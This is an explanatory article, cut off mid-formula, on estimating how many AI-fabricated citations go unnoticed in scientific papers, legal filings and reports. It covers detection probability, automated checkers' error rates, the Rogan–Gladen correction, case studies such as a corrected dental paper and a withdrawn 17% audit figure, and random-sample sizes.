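# Estimating how many AI fabrications go unnoticed in legal briefs, scientific papers and reports

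## What is being counted, and why caught cases cannot answer the question

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting plausible text, and they sometimes invent articles, court cases, quotations and figures. Some of these fabrications end up in legal briefs, journal papers and government-commissioned reports. Judges, editors and readers have caught many of them since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Nobody knows how many they have missed, and nobody can find out just by counting the caught cases more carefully.

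One case is unusually well documented. In *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices*, Duane, Ashley and Larkin (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could estimate a dental practice's carbon emissions. They caution in the introduction that chatbots invent references. In the next paragraph, they list ChatGPT's blind spots in environmental work. Reference 11, cited there, is given as a 2021 *Nature* article by Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science", but *Nature* published no such article.

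In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) reconstruct how it got there. The authors had asked ChatGPT to help find relevant references. Duane says they reviewed and verified all of them independently, but that this one, "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", still slipped in during drafting. It went unnoticed through submission and review at the *International Dental Journal*, which published the paper in January 2026. Google Scholar then automatically notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that he had been cited, but he did not recognise the work attributed to him. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the journal was wrong and the DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign) did not lead to the preprint. He reported the paper on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research,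 and the journal corrected it in March.

That discovery was largely luck, because the false reference named a living researcher who studies fabricated papers and receives citation alerts. Invented authors receive no alerts. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of 111 million references, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that authors named in fabricated references are 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real publication profile.

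The earlier stages don't offer much protection either. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, and 41.5% admitted to pasting in formatted references without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they do not check reference lists thoroughly, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake reference. The sample is small, but people tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so their actual habits may be worse.

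### The terms

A fabricated reference cites a work, case or document that does not exist. Reference 11 is also a chimeric reference, meaning a fabricated reference assembled from parts of real publications. Naddaf and Quill examine another, which a chatbot produced in an experiment. The article does not exist, but the listed first author works on the topic, the co-authors have published with her, the volume and page numbers suit the journal and year, and the DOI begins the way that journal's DOIs do.

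How an auditor defines fabrication changes the count considerably. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) searched computing-education papers published since 2021 and confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. Thirteen were entirely invented. The other 17 attached at least some false authors to a real title, so an auditor who checked only whether the title exists would have passed them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues defined fabrication by title in their 2026 letter to *The Lancet* (reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*). *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts references with substantially wrong author lists.

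Prevalence is the share of documents in a stated population that contain a fabrication at a stated time, so "one percent of papers" means little unless the reader knows which papers, and from when. To measure prevalence by sampling, an auditor needs a sampling frame, the full list of documents from which to draw at random. For biomedical papers, this could be PubMed Central's open-access collection. Reported fabrications can't serve as a sampling frame because they leave out the papers nobody complained about.

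Detection probability is the chance that a given check catches a fabrication, or that somebody catches it within a given time. A person or a program can perform the check. Its sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of fabrications it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine items it leaves alone. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are fabrications.

Precision is the easiest of these to measure, because it only requires checking the flagged items closely. Denny and colleagues narrowed 113,588 references to 464 candidates and confirmed 30 of them, which gives the narrowing step a precision of about 6.5%. Its sensitivity, or recall, is unknown, because nobody examined the other 113,000 references with the same care. According to Practical Neurology, the validation of the *Lancet* audit also estimated precision but not recall. Uncorrected low precision can make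 fabrication look far more common than it is. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a figure of 17% for surveys of AI research, but a re-audit using the papers' source files brought the rate of fabricated references down to about 0.14%.

### From caught cases to hidden ones

Let *T* be the true number of fabrications in some population, *C* the number caught, *H* the number still hidden and *p* the detection probability. On average,

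*C* = *p* × *T*

and therefore

*H* = *T* − *C* = *C* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

With 1,000 caught cases, the answer depends entirely on *p*:

| Detection probability | Caught | Hidden | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Someone who knows *C* exactly but nothing about *p* knows only that the total is at least 1,000. Likewise, a public list of court filings with invented cases gives only a minimum, even if it includes every caught case. Chance adds little uncertainty by comparison. If catches are independent of one another, it changes a count of 1,000 by about 3%, while the totals in the table differ by a factor of 50.

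The formula assumes that every caught case is a real fabrication; if some are not, *C* must first be multiplied by the precision of the catches. It also assumes that *p* is an average over all fabrications, including the well-disguised ones. Suppose a literature contains 1,000 crude inventions, each with a 50% chance of discovery, and 1,000 good chimeras, each with a 1% chance. Readers will catch about 510, nearly all of them crude. An analyst who infers from those catches that *p* is about one half will estimate a total of 1,020 fabrications, when there are 2,000.

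Trends in caught cases are ambiguous for the same reason. If people catch 100 fabrications one year and 300 the next, the total number may have tripled from 1,000 to 3,000, with *p* steady at 0.1. It may also have stayed at 1,000 while *p* rose to 0.3, or fallen to 600 while *p* rose to 0.5.

Checking has increased. Tips about fake references "have skyrocketed this year", according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), and a tip requires both a fake reference and someone who checks it. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she now takes steps to detect invented references that she did not take before 2025. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, instructed its reviewers to flag invented references in 2025, according to a conference statement quoted in *Machine learning research is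 not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

The *Lancet* audit removes most of this ambiguity by running the same check on every year's papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 had a fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 from 2025 and one in 2,828 from 2023. More vigilant readers cannot explain that rise, since the same program examined all the papers. The program's sensitivity could change if newer fabrications look different from older ones, but it would have to change enormously to account for a tenfold rise. The audit therefore gives much stronger evidence for the rise than for the rate in any one year.

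### Missed by the gatekeeper, or found by nobody

People use "undetected" for two situations. In one, a fabrication gets past the gatekeeper (the court, journal or client that could have stopped it) and an auditor finds it later. In the other, nobody ever finds it.

Most published evidence concerns fabrications that reviewers or moderators missed but researchers later found. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, each after review by three to five experts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass moderation at the preprint server arXiv, although moderators there are not trying to audit reference lists. Of the non-existent citations in a set of biology preprints, 85.3% were still there in the journal version. These percentages cover only references that the researchers'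 own search failed to match to a real work, so any fabrication that the search wrongly matched is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

"Caught" also needs defining, since it could mean noticed, recorded or corrected. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 44.4% of respondents either privately check a suspicious reference or ignore it, so a reader can notice a fake without anybody recording it. A recorded fake seldom leads to a correction. Topaz said in ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. Counting cases by correction notices would therefore give a *p* of about 0.016, or some 60 uncorrected papers for every corrected one, even among papers an auditor has already flagged.

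### Rates per reference and rates per document

The reference-level rate is the share of all references that are fabricated, and the document-level rate is the share of documents with at least one fabricated reference. If 1,000 papers have 40 references each and 40 of the 40,000 references are fabricated, the reference-level rate is 0.1%. The document-level rate is 4% if those 40 references are in 40 different papers, but 0.4% if they are in four papers with ten each.

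Real audits show the same spread. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that the *Lancet* team found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, or about 1 in 24,000. These appeared in 2,810 of roughly 2.5 million papers, or about 1 in 890. The audit also uses a third unit, fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which was 56.9 in early 2026. In that period 1 paper in 277 was affected, or about 36 per 10,000, so an affected paper had 1.6 fabricated references on average. Topaz told ThePrint that 91% of affected papers had only one or two, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fake.

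Because papers often have long reference lists, a small share of fabricated references can affect a larger share of papers. Russinovich and colleagues found that likely fabrications usually made up less than 1% of references at four computer-science conferences. Yet at two of them, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, about one 2025 paper in twenty had at least two likely fabrications. Converting between the rate per reference and the rate per paper requires knowing how the fabrications cluster.

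### Whether AI made it up

Even when a reference is known to be fabricated, attributing it to a chatbot is a further inference, and usually a less certain one, because people were citing non-existent works long before chatbots. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly from 2000 and cited by 398 entries in the Web of Science index. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. The reference also appeared in the template for conference papers, and the most likely explanation for most of the citations is that authors forgot to delete it.

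Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a non-existent paper that had 43 citations, some from articles dated 2019 and 2021. He suspects typing errors, careless copying and the merging of two similar papers, though he also doubts whether those dates are right. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a search for the fake paper can seem to confirm that it exists. A person writing a paper in 2026 may also copy a reference that a chatbot invented in 2024.

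A model can also garble a real reference instead of inventing one. The NeurIPS statement in *Machine learning research is not serious research* points out that an author may give a model a partial description of a real source and ask it to format the reference. If the model makes errors, the result may look the same as a reference to a source that does not exist.

Researchers therefore tend to attribute fabrications to AI in aggregate, if at all. They start with references that have no match in the databases, some of which are genuine works that the databases lack. The rate of unmatched references before chatbots came into wide use is the baseline, and it reflects ordinary errors and gaps in coverage. Zhao and colleagues call only the excess over that baseline "hallucinated" and do not label any single reference as AI-generated. Xu and colleagues also decline to attribute individual cases.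 They found an invalid citation in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers in every year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. The *Lancet* letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell authorship) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes, along with careless use of AI. The timing does suggest AI, since Denny and colleagues looked back to 2021 and could verify fabrications only in papers from 2025 and 2026. For a single reference, an admission like Duane's is about the best evidence available, and few authors make one.

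### Why references get most of the attention

Fabricated figures, quotations and findings may do more harm than fabricated references, but checking them takes an expert and a lot of time. Anyone with a database can check whether a reference leads to a real work. Russinovich and colleagues call citations "a more auditable surface" for this reason, and put the cost of checking one conference's papers at about four cents each. Zhao and colleagues consider science the best case for such work because it has indexes and layers of review. They expect fabrication to be more common and harder to find in legal filings and government reports, which is a reasonable guess but can't be tested with their data.

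Looking up a source shows whether it exists, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The corrected dental paper now cites a preprint that anyone can find, a study of odd phrasing in scientific papers. A person would have to read the preprint to judge whether it bears on ChatGPT's handling of environmental data.

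## How automated citation checks work, and how to correct their counts

Auditors can't look up millions of references by hand, so they have a program search for each one, and people then examine those it could not match. The program flags some genuine references and misses some fabricated ones. If only one reference in a thousand is fabricated, the genuine references it flags can easily outnumber the fabricated ones it flags. An audit that reports every flagged reference as a fabrication can then be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

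### From a PDF to a verdict

The program begins by extracting the reference list. Most auditors have only a PDF, which records where each character sits on the page but not where a reference starts or ends. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited 17,842 computational-linguistics papers for *HalluCitation Matters* and found that GROBID, a common tool for parsing scientific PDFs, often lost the references after a page break, so a list of 50 could shrink to about 10. No later step can find a fabrication among the lost references. Extraction also causes false alarms when the program mistakes a scrap of a table for a reference, because the scrap will not match anything.

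Next, the program splits each reference into title, authors, venue and year. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AtomGPT, a checker that uses a language model for this step, on 100 references known to be fabricated. AtomGPT extracted authors from 78 of them and a venue from only 44. The model can also split the same reference differently from one run to the next.

If the reference has an identifier, such as a DOI, the program checks where it leads. A DOI that leads nowhere may be a sign of fabrication, but it can also have an innocent explanation. H. Kemal İlter notes in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that the ACM Digital Library displays some unregistered identifiers beginning with 10.5555 as DOIs, and these never resolve. Many genuine references have no DOI. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test set of 2,526 references,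 and only 46% of the genuine ones had a DOI. A check that looked only at DOIs caught 22% of the fabricated ones.

A working identifier doesn't prove that a reference is genuine either. One chimeric reference in İlter's audit gives the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only tests whether the number works will accept this reference. A better program retrieves the title registered under that number and compares it with the cited title.

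Web addresses need a similar check, because real pages disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as hallucinated only if the archive had no copy. Of the links that OpenAI's research agent cited, 10.1% were dead, but only 3.5% were both dead and missing from the archive. The method still wrongly flags real pages that the archive never captured. It would also have flagged many pages that block automated visitors, but the researchers excluded these after finding that 99.7% of them opened in an ordinary browser.

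The program then searches for the work in indexes such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. These indexes often lack books, theses, workshop papers and articles in regional journals. Translated titles can also prevent a match. ICLR (2026), a leading AI conference, reported that its checker flagged a paper with a non-English title because the citation gave the title in English translation. Requiring a match in every index flags more genuine references, since each index has different gaps. When Kim and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 access to three databases, it tended to flag a reference if any one of them returned nothing, and it flagged 48% of the genuine references. They recommend flagging a reference only if several databases all lack it.

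Searching more databases reduces false alarms but can increase misses, because some databases contain fake entries. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the ACL 2024 conference. No such paper exists, but more than one published paper cites it. As Tay explained, Google Scholar creates entries from other papers' reference lists. An undetected fake citation can therefore make later citations of the same nonexistent paper look genuine.

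Once the search returns candidates, the program measures how similar they are to the cited work. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer title

Sakai and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 for a match, and İlter required 0.85. Raising the threshold catches more fakes that resemble real papers, but it also flags more genuine references with shortened or revised titles.

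Checking author names can expose a fake reference that has a convincing title. In the AtomGPT test, the fabricated references averaged 62 out of 100 for title similarity to the closest real paper, but only 8 for author similarity. AtomGPT nevertheless gives the title 60% of the weight, the authors 25% and the venue 15%, and it substitutes the title score for any missing field. One fake with a perfect title match, a third of the authors' surnames right and no venue therefore scored 0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3, above the threshold of 80 for "verified". The checker labelled 66 of the 100 fakes "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified", so its sensitivity was either 66% or 94%, depending on whether "partial" counts as a flag.

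İlter found author comparison much less useful, as it exposed only two of nine chimeric references. The program can compare authors only after it finds the real work, and for five of the nine, the search failed because the titles had been altered too much. The choice of test cases may also explain part of the difference. The 100 fakes in the AtomGPT test came from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, which had found them with its own automated checker, so the set probably contains few fakes that such checkers tend to miss.

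An automated check also needs a rule for references it cannot verify. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examined 40,840 citations written by language models. Academic indexes do not cover US case law, so the researchers looked up legal citations in CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and labelled those without a match "unverifiable". They classified 43% of all citations as fabricated and 35% as unverifiable. Counting both groups as fabricated would have raised the reported rate to 78%.

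Finally, people review the flags. The program that Sakai and colleagues used flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers, and the researchers confirmed a fabrication in 295 of them. The share of papers with a confirmed fabrication rose with the number of flags, from 5% of papers with one flag to 61% of those with four and all ten papers with nine or more. Reviewing only papers with at least three flags would have reduced the number to read from 2,950 to 168, but the researchers would have found only 96 of the 295 papers with fabrications.

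### From 17% to 0.14%

In January 2026, İlter published an audit of 50 survey papers about language models. İlter reported that 939 of their 5,514 citations (17.0%) were "phantoms" that led to no real source, and took this as evidence of endemic fabrication. A reader then asked how that figure related to the paper's own breakdown, in which 78.5% of the phantoms were parsing failures. İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the result in a second version, dated November 2026.

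The second audit covered the same 50 papers but read each bibliography from the LaTeX source, the text files that produce the PDF. This yielded 9,281 references. The program matched 8,645 of them to real works and found another 41 that were real but had a faulty identifier. It set aside 269 that it could not check or that were web pages, software and the like. İlter reviewed the remaining 326 by hand, with help from the AI model Claude, and judged 13 to be fabricated. That is 0.14% of the 9,012 checkable references, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%.

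İlter attributes the first version's result and its interpretation to four errors. One was a search pattern for DOIs that did not stop where the DOI ended. If the PDF extraction had lost a space, the program joined the DOI to the next word, looked up the combination and recorded it as an invented identifier. Another was that the program extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contain a third of the references and nine of the 13 fabrications.

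The other two errors affected the interpretation. The first version gave statistics for individual papers that İlter could not reproduce from the archived data, which recorded the 16 unread papers as zeros. It also described the rate as "stable" and claimed to cover 16 months, but the papers spanned only four and a half.

İlter also traced the 939 phantoms flagged by the first audit and found no fabrications among them. The new program automatically matched 652 to the works cited. Another 42 were real works with faulty details, web pages and similar material, or references the program had not checked. İlter reviewed 37 by hand, and none was fabricated. The last 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

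Even the improved program was bad at identifying fabrications. It flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, 37 because it found no similar title and 12 because their identifier belonged to a different work. Only five of the 13 actual fabrications were among them. The other eight had titles between 50% and 85% similar to a real one, so the program classed them as "partial matches", along with 269 other references that were mostly genuine. The fabrications resembled real works because most of them borrowed from real works. One attributes a paper called ContrastiveMix, about understanding spoken language, to Lin, Chen and Liu. Do, Lee and Hwang wrote the real ContrastiveMix paper, which concerns a different task. If İlter had reported all 49 flagged references as fabrications, the rate would have been 0.54%, almost four times too high.

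The 0.14% could still be too low. İlter compared authors only for references that the program had failed to verify, so a real title with invented authors could pass. The check may have missed many fabrications this way, since more than half of those that Denny and colleagues confirmed were of this kind. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because it treats references as independent, while 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. Leaving out the paper with the most fabrications would halve the rate, to about 0.07%.

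### Correcting for a checker's errors

If auditors know how often a checker errs, they can correct its count without reviewing every flag. Epidemiologists have used the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of positive results. For references, let *π* be the true share that is fabricated, *f* the share that the checker flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The checker flags a share *Se* of the fabricated references and a share 1 − *Sp* of the genuine ones, so

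*f* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *π*)

Collecting the terms in *π* gives

*f* = *π* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

and therefore

*π* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Suppose 100 of 100,000 references are fabricated, a true rate of 0.1%, and the checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. It flags 80 of the fabricated references and 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones. The flagged rate is 1.079%, almost eleven times the true rate. The formula recovers the truth:

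(0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 / 0.79 = 0.001

This works only if the auditor has the specificity almost exactly right. The next table shows what happens when the auditor assumes 0.99 but the real figure is slightly different.

| Real specificity | References flagged | Estimated rate, assuming 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.991 | 979 | −0.03% |
| 0.990 | 1,079 | 0.10% |
| 0.989 | 1,179 | 0.23% |
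| 0.980 | 2,078 | 1.36% |

If the specificity is really 0.989, the estimate more than doubles. If it is 0.991, the estimate is negative, which is impossible, so the assumed specificity is probably wrong. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the real sensitivity were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the estimate would only fall from 0.10% to 0.09%.

The formula for the estimate's variance shows the same asymmetry:

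variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *Se*(1 − *Se*)*π*²/*m* + *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*)²/*r*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of references in the audit, and *m* and *r* are the numbers of fabricated and genuine references used to test the checker. When *π* is 0.001, the factor for sensitivity, *π*², is one millionth, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters. The factor for specificity, (1 − *π*)², is almost exactly one. To estimate a specificity of 0.99 to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to run the checker on about 38,000 references known to be genuine. Even then, the estimate of a 0.1% fabrication rate would have a margin of error of more than 0.1 percentage points.

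In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women surveyed in East Africa tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%. However, the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, so the standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself. Many published intervals would leave out this uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes four ways to calculate an interval. Three treat sensitivity and specificity as known. The fourth, by Rogan and Gladen themselves, allows for uncertainty about them but performs poorly.

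The correction also needs a checker that is clearly better than chance. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result becomes unstable when *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. At zero, the checker flags genuine and fabricated references at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents, notes that a check with low sensitivity may also flag nothing at all, which leaves no signal to correct.

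Fabricated references are rare enough that it usually makes more sense to review the flags. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, faced the same difficulty at a rate of about one in a thousand. Its solution was to apply the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had selected, where real cases are far more common. An auditor of references can have people check every flag. If they remove all the false alarms, specificity is effectively 1 and the formula shrinks to

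*π* = confirmed rate / *Se*.

In the example, 80 fabrications are confirmed among 100,000 references. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of 100 fabrications, which is again 0.1%. The auditor still needs to know the sensitivity, but no longer needs to know the specificity to three decimal places.

### What the unflagged references hide

Reviewers cannot work out the check's sensitivity from the flags alone, because the flags don't show how many fabrications the check missed. In the example, reviewers would confirm 80 of 1,079 flags, a precision of 7.4%, whether the unflagged references contain 20 more fabrications or 720. The sensitivity would be 80% in the first case and 10% in the second.

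Most audits, including the *Lancet* audit, stop there, so their counts are minimums. The same is true of the count from ACL, the computational-linguistics conference, which ran an automated check on its accepted papers in 2026 and found over 100 that cited non-existent literature.

To estimate how many fabrications the automated check missed, an auditor can draw a random sample of the unflagged references and check them as carefully as the flagged ones. But so few of them are fabricated that the sample has to be very large. In the example, the 98,921 unflagged references contain 20 fabrications, or one in about 5,000. A sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and that result would rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%, so there could still be almost 300 hidden fabrications. The auditor would have to check about 15,000 references for a 95% chance of finding even one.

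An auditor can work more efficiently by sampling heavily where misses are likely and then weighting the results to represent the whole. *Counting the Uncounted* samples extra cases from the range where its model's predictions are uncertain. For references, an obvious place to look is among the partial matches, which included eight of the 13 fabrications in İlter's study. Denny and colleagues looked for candidates among the references their program had not matched and among matched ones whose details, especially the authors, disagreed with the record. The sample still needs some clean-looking references, because a fabrication that copies a real title exactly will look clean too.

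Running the checker on known fabrications takes less work, but it measures sensitivity only for fabrications like those in the test, and it doesn't measure false alarms. As Neralla and colleagues point out, a checker that flagged every reference would get a perfect score on their 100 fakes. Researchers can also plant fabrications in documents and count how many a check catches.

### How well current checkers do

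Tests published in 2026 suggest that most checkers produce far too many false alarms for anyone to report their raw counts. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five freely available tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors and venues as well as works they could not find. Their counts imply these rates:

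| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 72% |

HalRef flagged 75% of the good references and 73% of the problematic ones, so its flags were useless for telling them apart in this test. The test was small and the documents had an unusually large share of bad references, but sampling error can't plausibly explain why all these tools fell so far below the 99% specificity in the worked example.

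Kim and colleagues used a much larger set of references and asked twelve language models to judge them without searching. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine references but caught just 48% of fabricated ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of fabrications but also flagged 70% of genuine references. If 2% of references were fabricated, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be correct, the best precision among the language models. If 0.1% were fabricated, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The researchers got their best result by combining their own database checker with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The combination caught 99% of fabrications and flagged 3.7% of genuine references. They regard that as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the test. Newer models may well do better, but their false-alarm rate would have to fall a long way before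 they could be used without human review.

These error rates also vary, which is a serious problem for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15% of the same references in September. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. An auditor who used GPT-5.1 to compare those years would find a large apparent rise in fabrication even if the true rate had stayed the same.

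A specificity measured on clean test data can be useless for real papers. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on two sets of references. The genuine references in one set came from clean database records, and those in the other came from manuscripts. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the clean set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the manuscript set, so its specificity fell from 100% to 52%. An auditor who applied the correction to the manuscript set using error rates from the clean set would estimate that 57% of the references were fake, when the true share was 14%.

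Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial fakes are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of both the artificial fakes and the real ones. That supports the figure for sensitivity but not the one for specificity, because GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of genuine references in the clean set and 47% in the manuscripts.

### When the database determines the rate

Gaps in a database can produce almost all of the fabrication rate that an automated check measures. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four language models 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program then checked whether each statute article they cited appeared in a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions. With an early version of the database, which held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later the database had grown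 to 331 million records, and the figure for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. The ranking of the models also changed, but the differences between them were too small to be reliable with either version.

The size of the effect depends on how often courts cite each article. If courts have cited an article *k* times and the database has captured a random share *p* of all citations, the chance that the article appears in it at all is

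1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

When a database captures one citation in a thousand, an article that courts have cited 5,000 times has a 99% chance of appearing in it, and one they have cited 100 times has about a 10% chance. Checking an article against the early database therefore mostly tested whether courts cited it often. Using only citation counts and this formula, Ovcharov reproduced the early scores with an average error of 1.8 percentage points.

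Ovcharov then looked up flagged citations in a separate register of legislation. The early database had rejected 54 different citations in a fifth system's answers, and all 54 were to real articles. The larger database rejected only four citations across all the systems. Two were clearly invented, including one to article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at 193, and one was to a real article that no court decision in the database had cited.

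The fourth was article 261 of the Labour Code. The code runs to article 265, but the register has no text for 261 in any edition. Ovcharov could not tell whether parliament had repealed it, the register was incomplete, or the model had made it up. He expects gaps in databases to cause more trouble in common-law countries, where lawyers mainly cite past cases and databases cover cases less completely than statutes, but he has not tested this.

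## Checking a random sample of documents

The most direct way to estimate prevalence is to draw documents at random from a full list and check every reference in them by hand. The share of sampled documents with a fabrication then estimates the share in the whole list, including the documents nobody has complained about. This estimate doesn't depend on how well a program reads PDFs or on which works a database covers. But fabrications are rare enough that the sample has to be very large, and checking it by hand takes so much work that most published audits take shortcuts.

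### The list, the check and the doubtful cases

The auditor first needs a sampling frame, a list that includes every document once. Denny and colleagues had an unusually good one because the computing society ACM gave them the metadata for its entire digital library. They still had to remove journal catalogues and lists of proceedings from the 1.3 million files. Papers from one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, also appear twice for the years up to 2009, under different DOIs. This didn't affect their audit, which covered papers since 2021, but in a random sample of the whole library the duplicated papers would have been twice as likely as others to be selected.

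A larger sample can't make up for documents missing from the list it is drawn from. If the list covers only open-access papers, the estimate applies only to open-access papers, however many the auditor checks.

The auditor also needs to decide in advance what counts as a thorough check. For the *Nature* analysis that Naddaf and Quill describe, journalists followed the link or DOI, then searched the web, and then looked through the cited journal's archives. Denny and colleagues had one reviewer search for each suspicious reference and passed those without a credible record to a second reviewer. They also compared references with the published PDF and found that, of 828 references that seemed to have the wrong authors, 229 were correct in the PDF and wrong only in ACM's data.

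Some references will remain doubtful after all this, such as an article in a regional journal with no online archive. The auditor shouldn't replace documents containing such references with easier ones, because documents that are hard to check may well contain more fabrications. Financial auditors usually count a selected document as an error if they cannot examine it. That is too harsh for references, since many obscure works are real. Reporting the rate with doubtful references counted first as genuine and then as fabricated is better, as İlter does in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* The re-audit left four references unresolved, and the published rate of 0.14% rises to 0.19% if they are counted as fabricated.

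### How many documents

If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen documents contains a fabrication, the usual 95% margin of error is

*d* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the sample needed for a given margin is therefore

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

The *Lancet* audit's rate for early 2026, which Retraction Watch reported as one paper in 277, is about 0.36%. To estimate a rate of that size to within 0.1 percentage points, an auditor needs

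*n* = 3.84 × 0.0036 × 0.9964 / 0.001² ≈ 13,800 documents.

Only about 50 of the sampled documents would contain a fabrication. If each document has 40 references, the auditor would have to look up about 550,000 references. At three minutes each, that would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. Widening the margin of error to 0.2 percentage points reduces the sample to about 3,400 documents, but the result could then be anything from 0.16% to 0.56%.

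The size of the literature hardly affects how many papers the auditor needs to sample. The number is about 13,800 whether there are 700,000 papers to draw from or 7 million. It falls substantially only when the sample would be a large part of the population. For a conference with 5,000 papers, it is about 3,700.

Stevenson (2021) warns in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* that a margin such as "within 10%" is ambiguous, because some formulas take the margin in percentage points and others take it as a fraction of the rate. In Stevenson's example, estimating the prevalence of a cattle disease to within a fifth of its true value takes 545 animals if the expected prevalence is 15%. The same relative precision for a rate of 0.36% takes about 26,600 papers.

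The simple margin of error also breaks down when the sample contains only a few fabrications. If three documents in 1,000 have one, it gives an interval from −0.04% to 0.64%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval, which İlter used, avoids this. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

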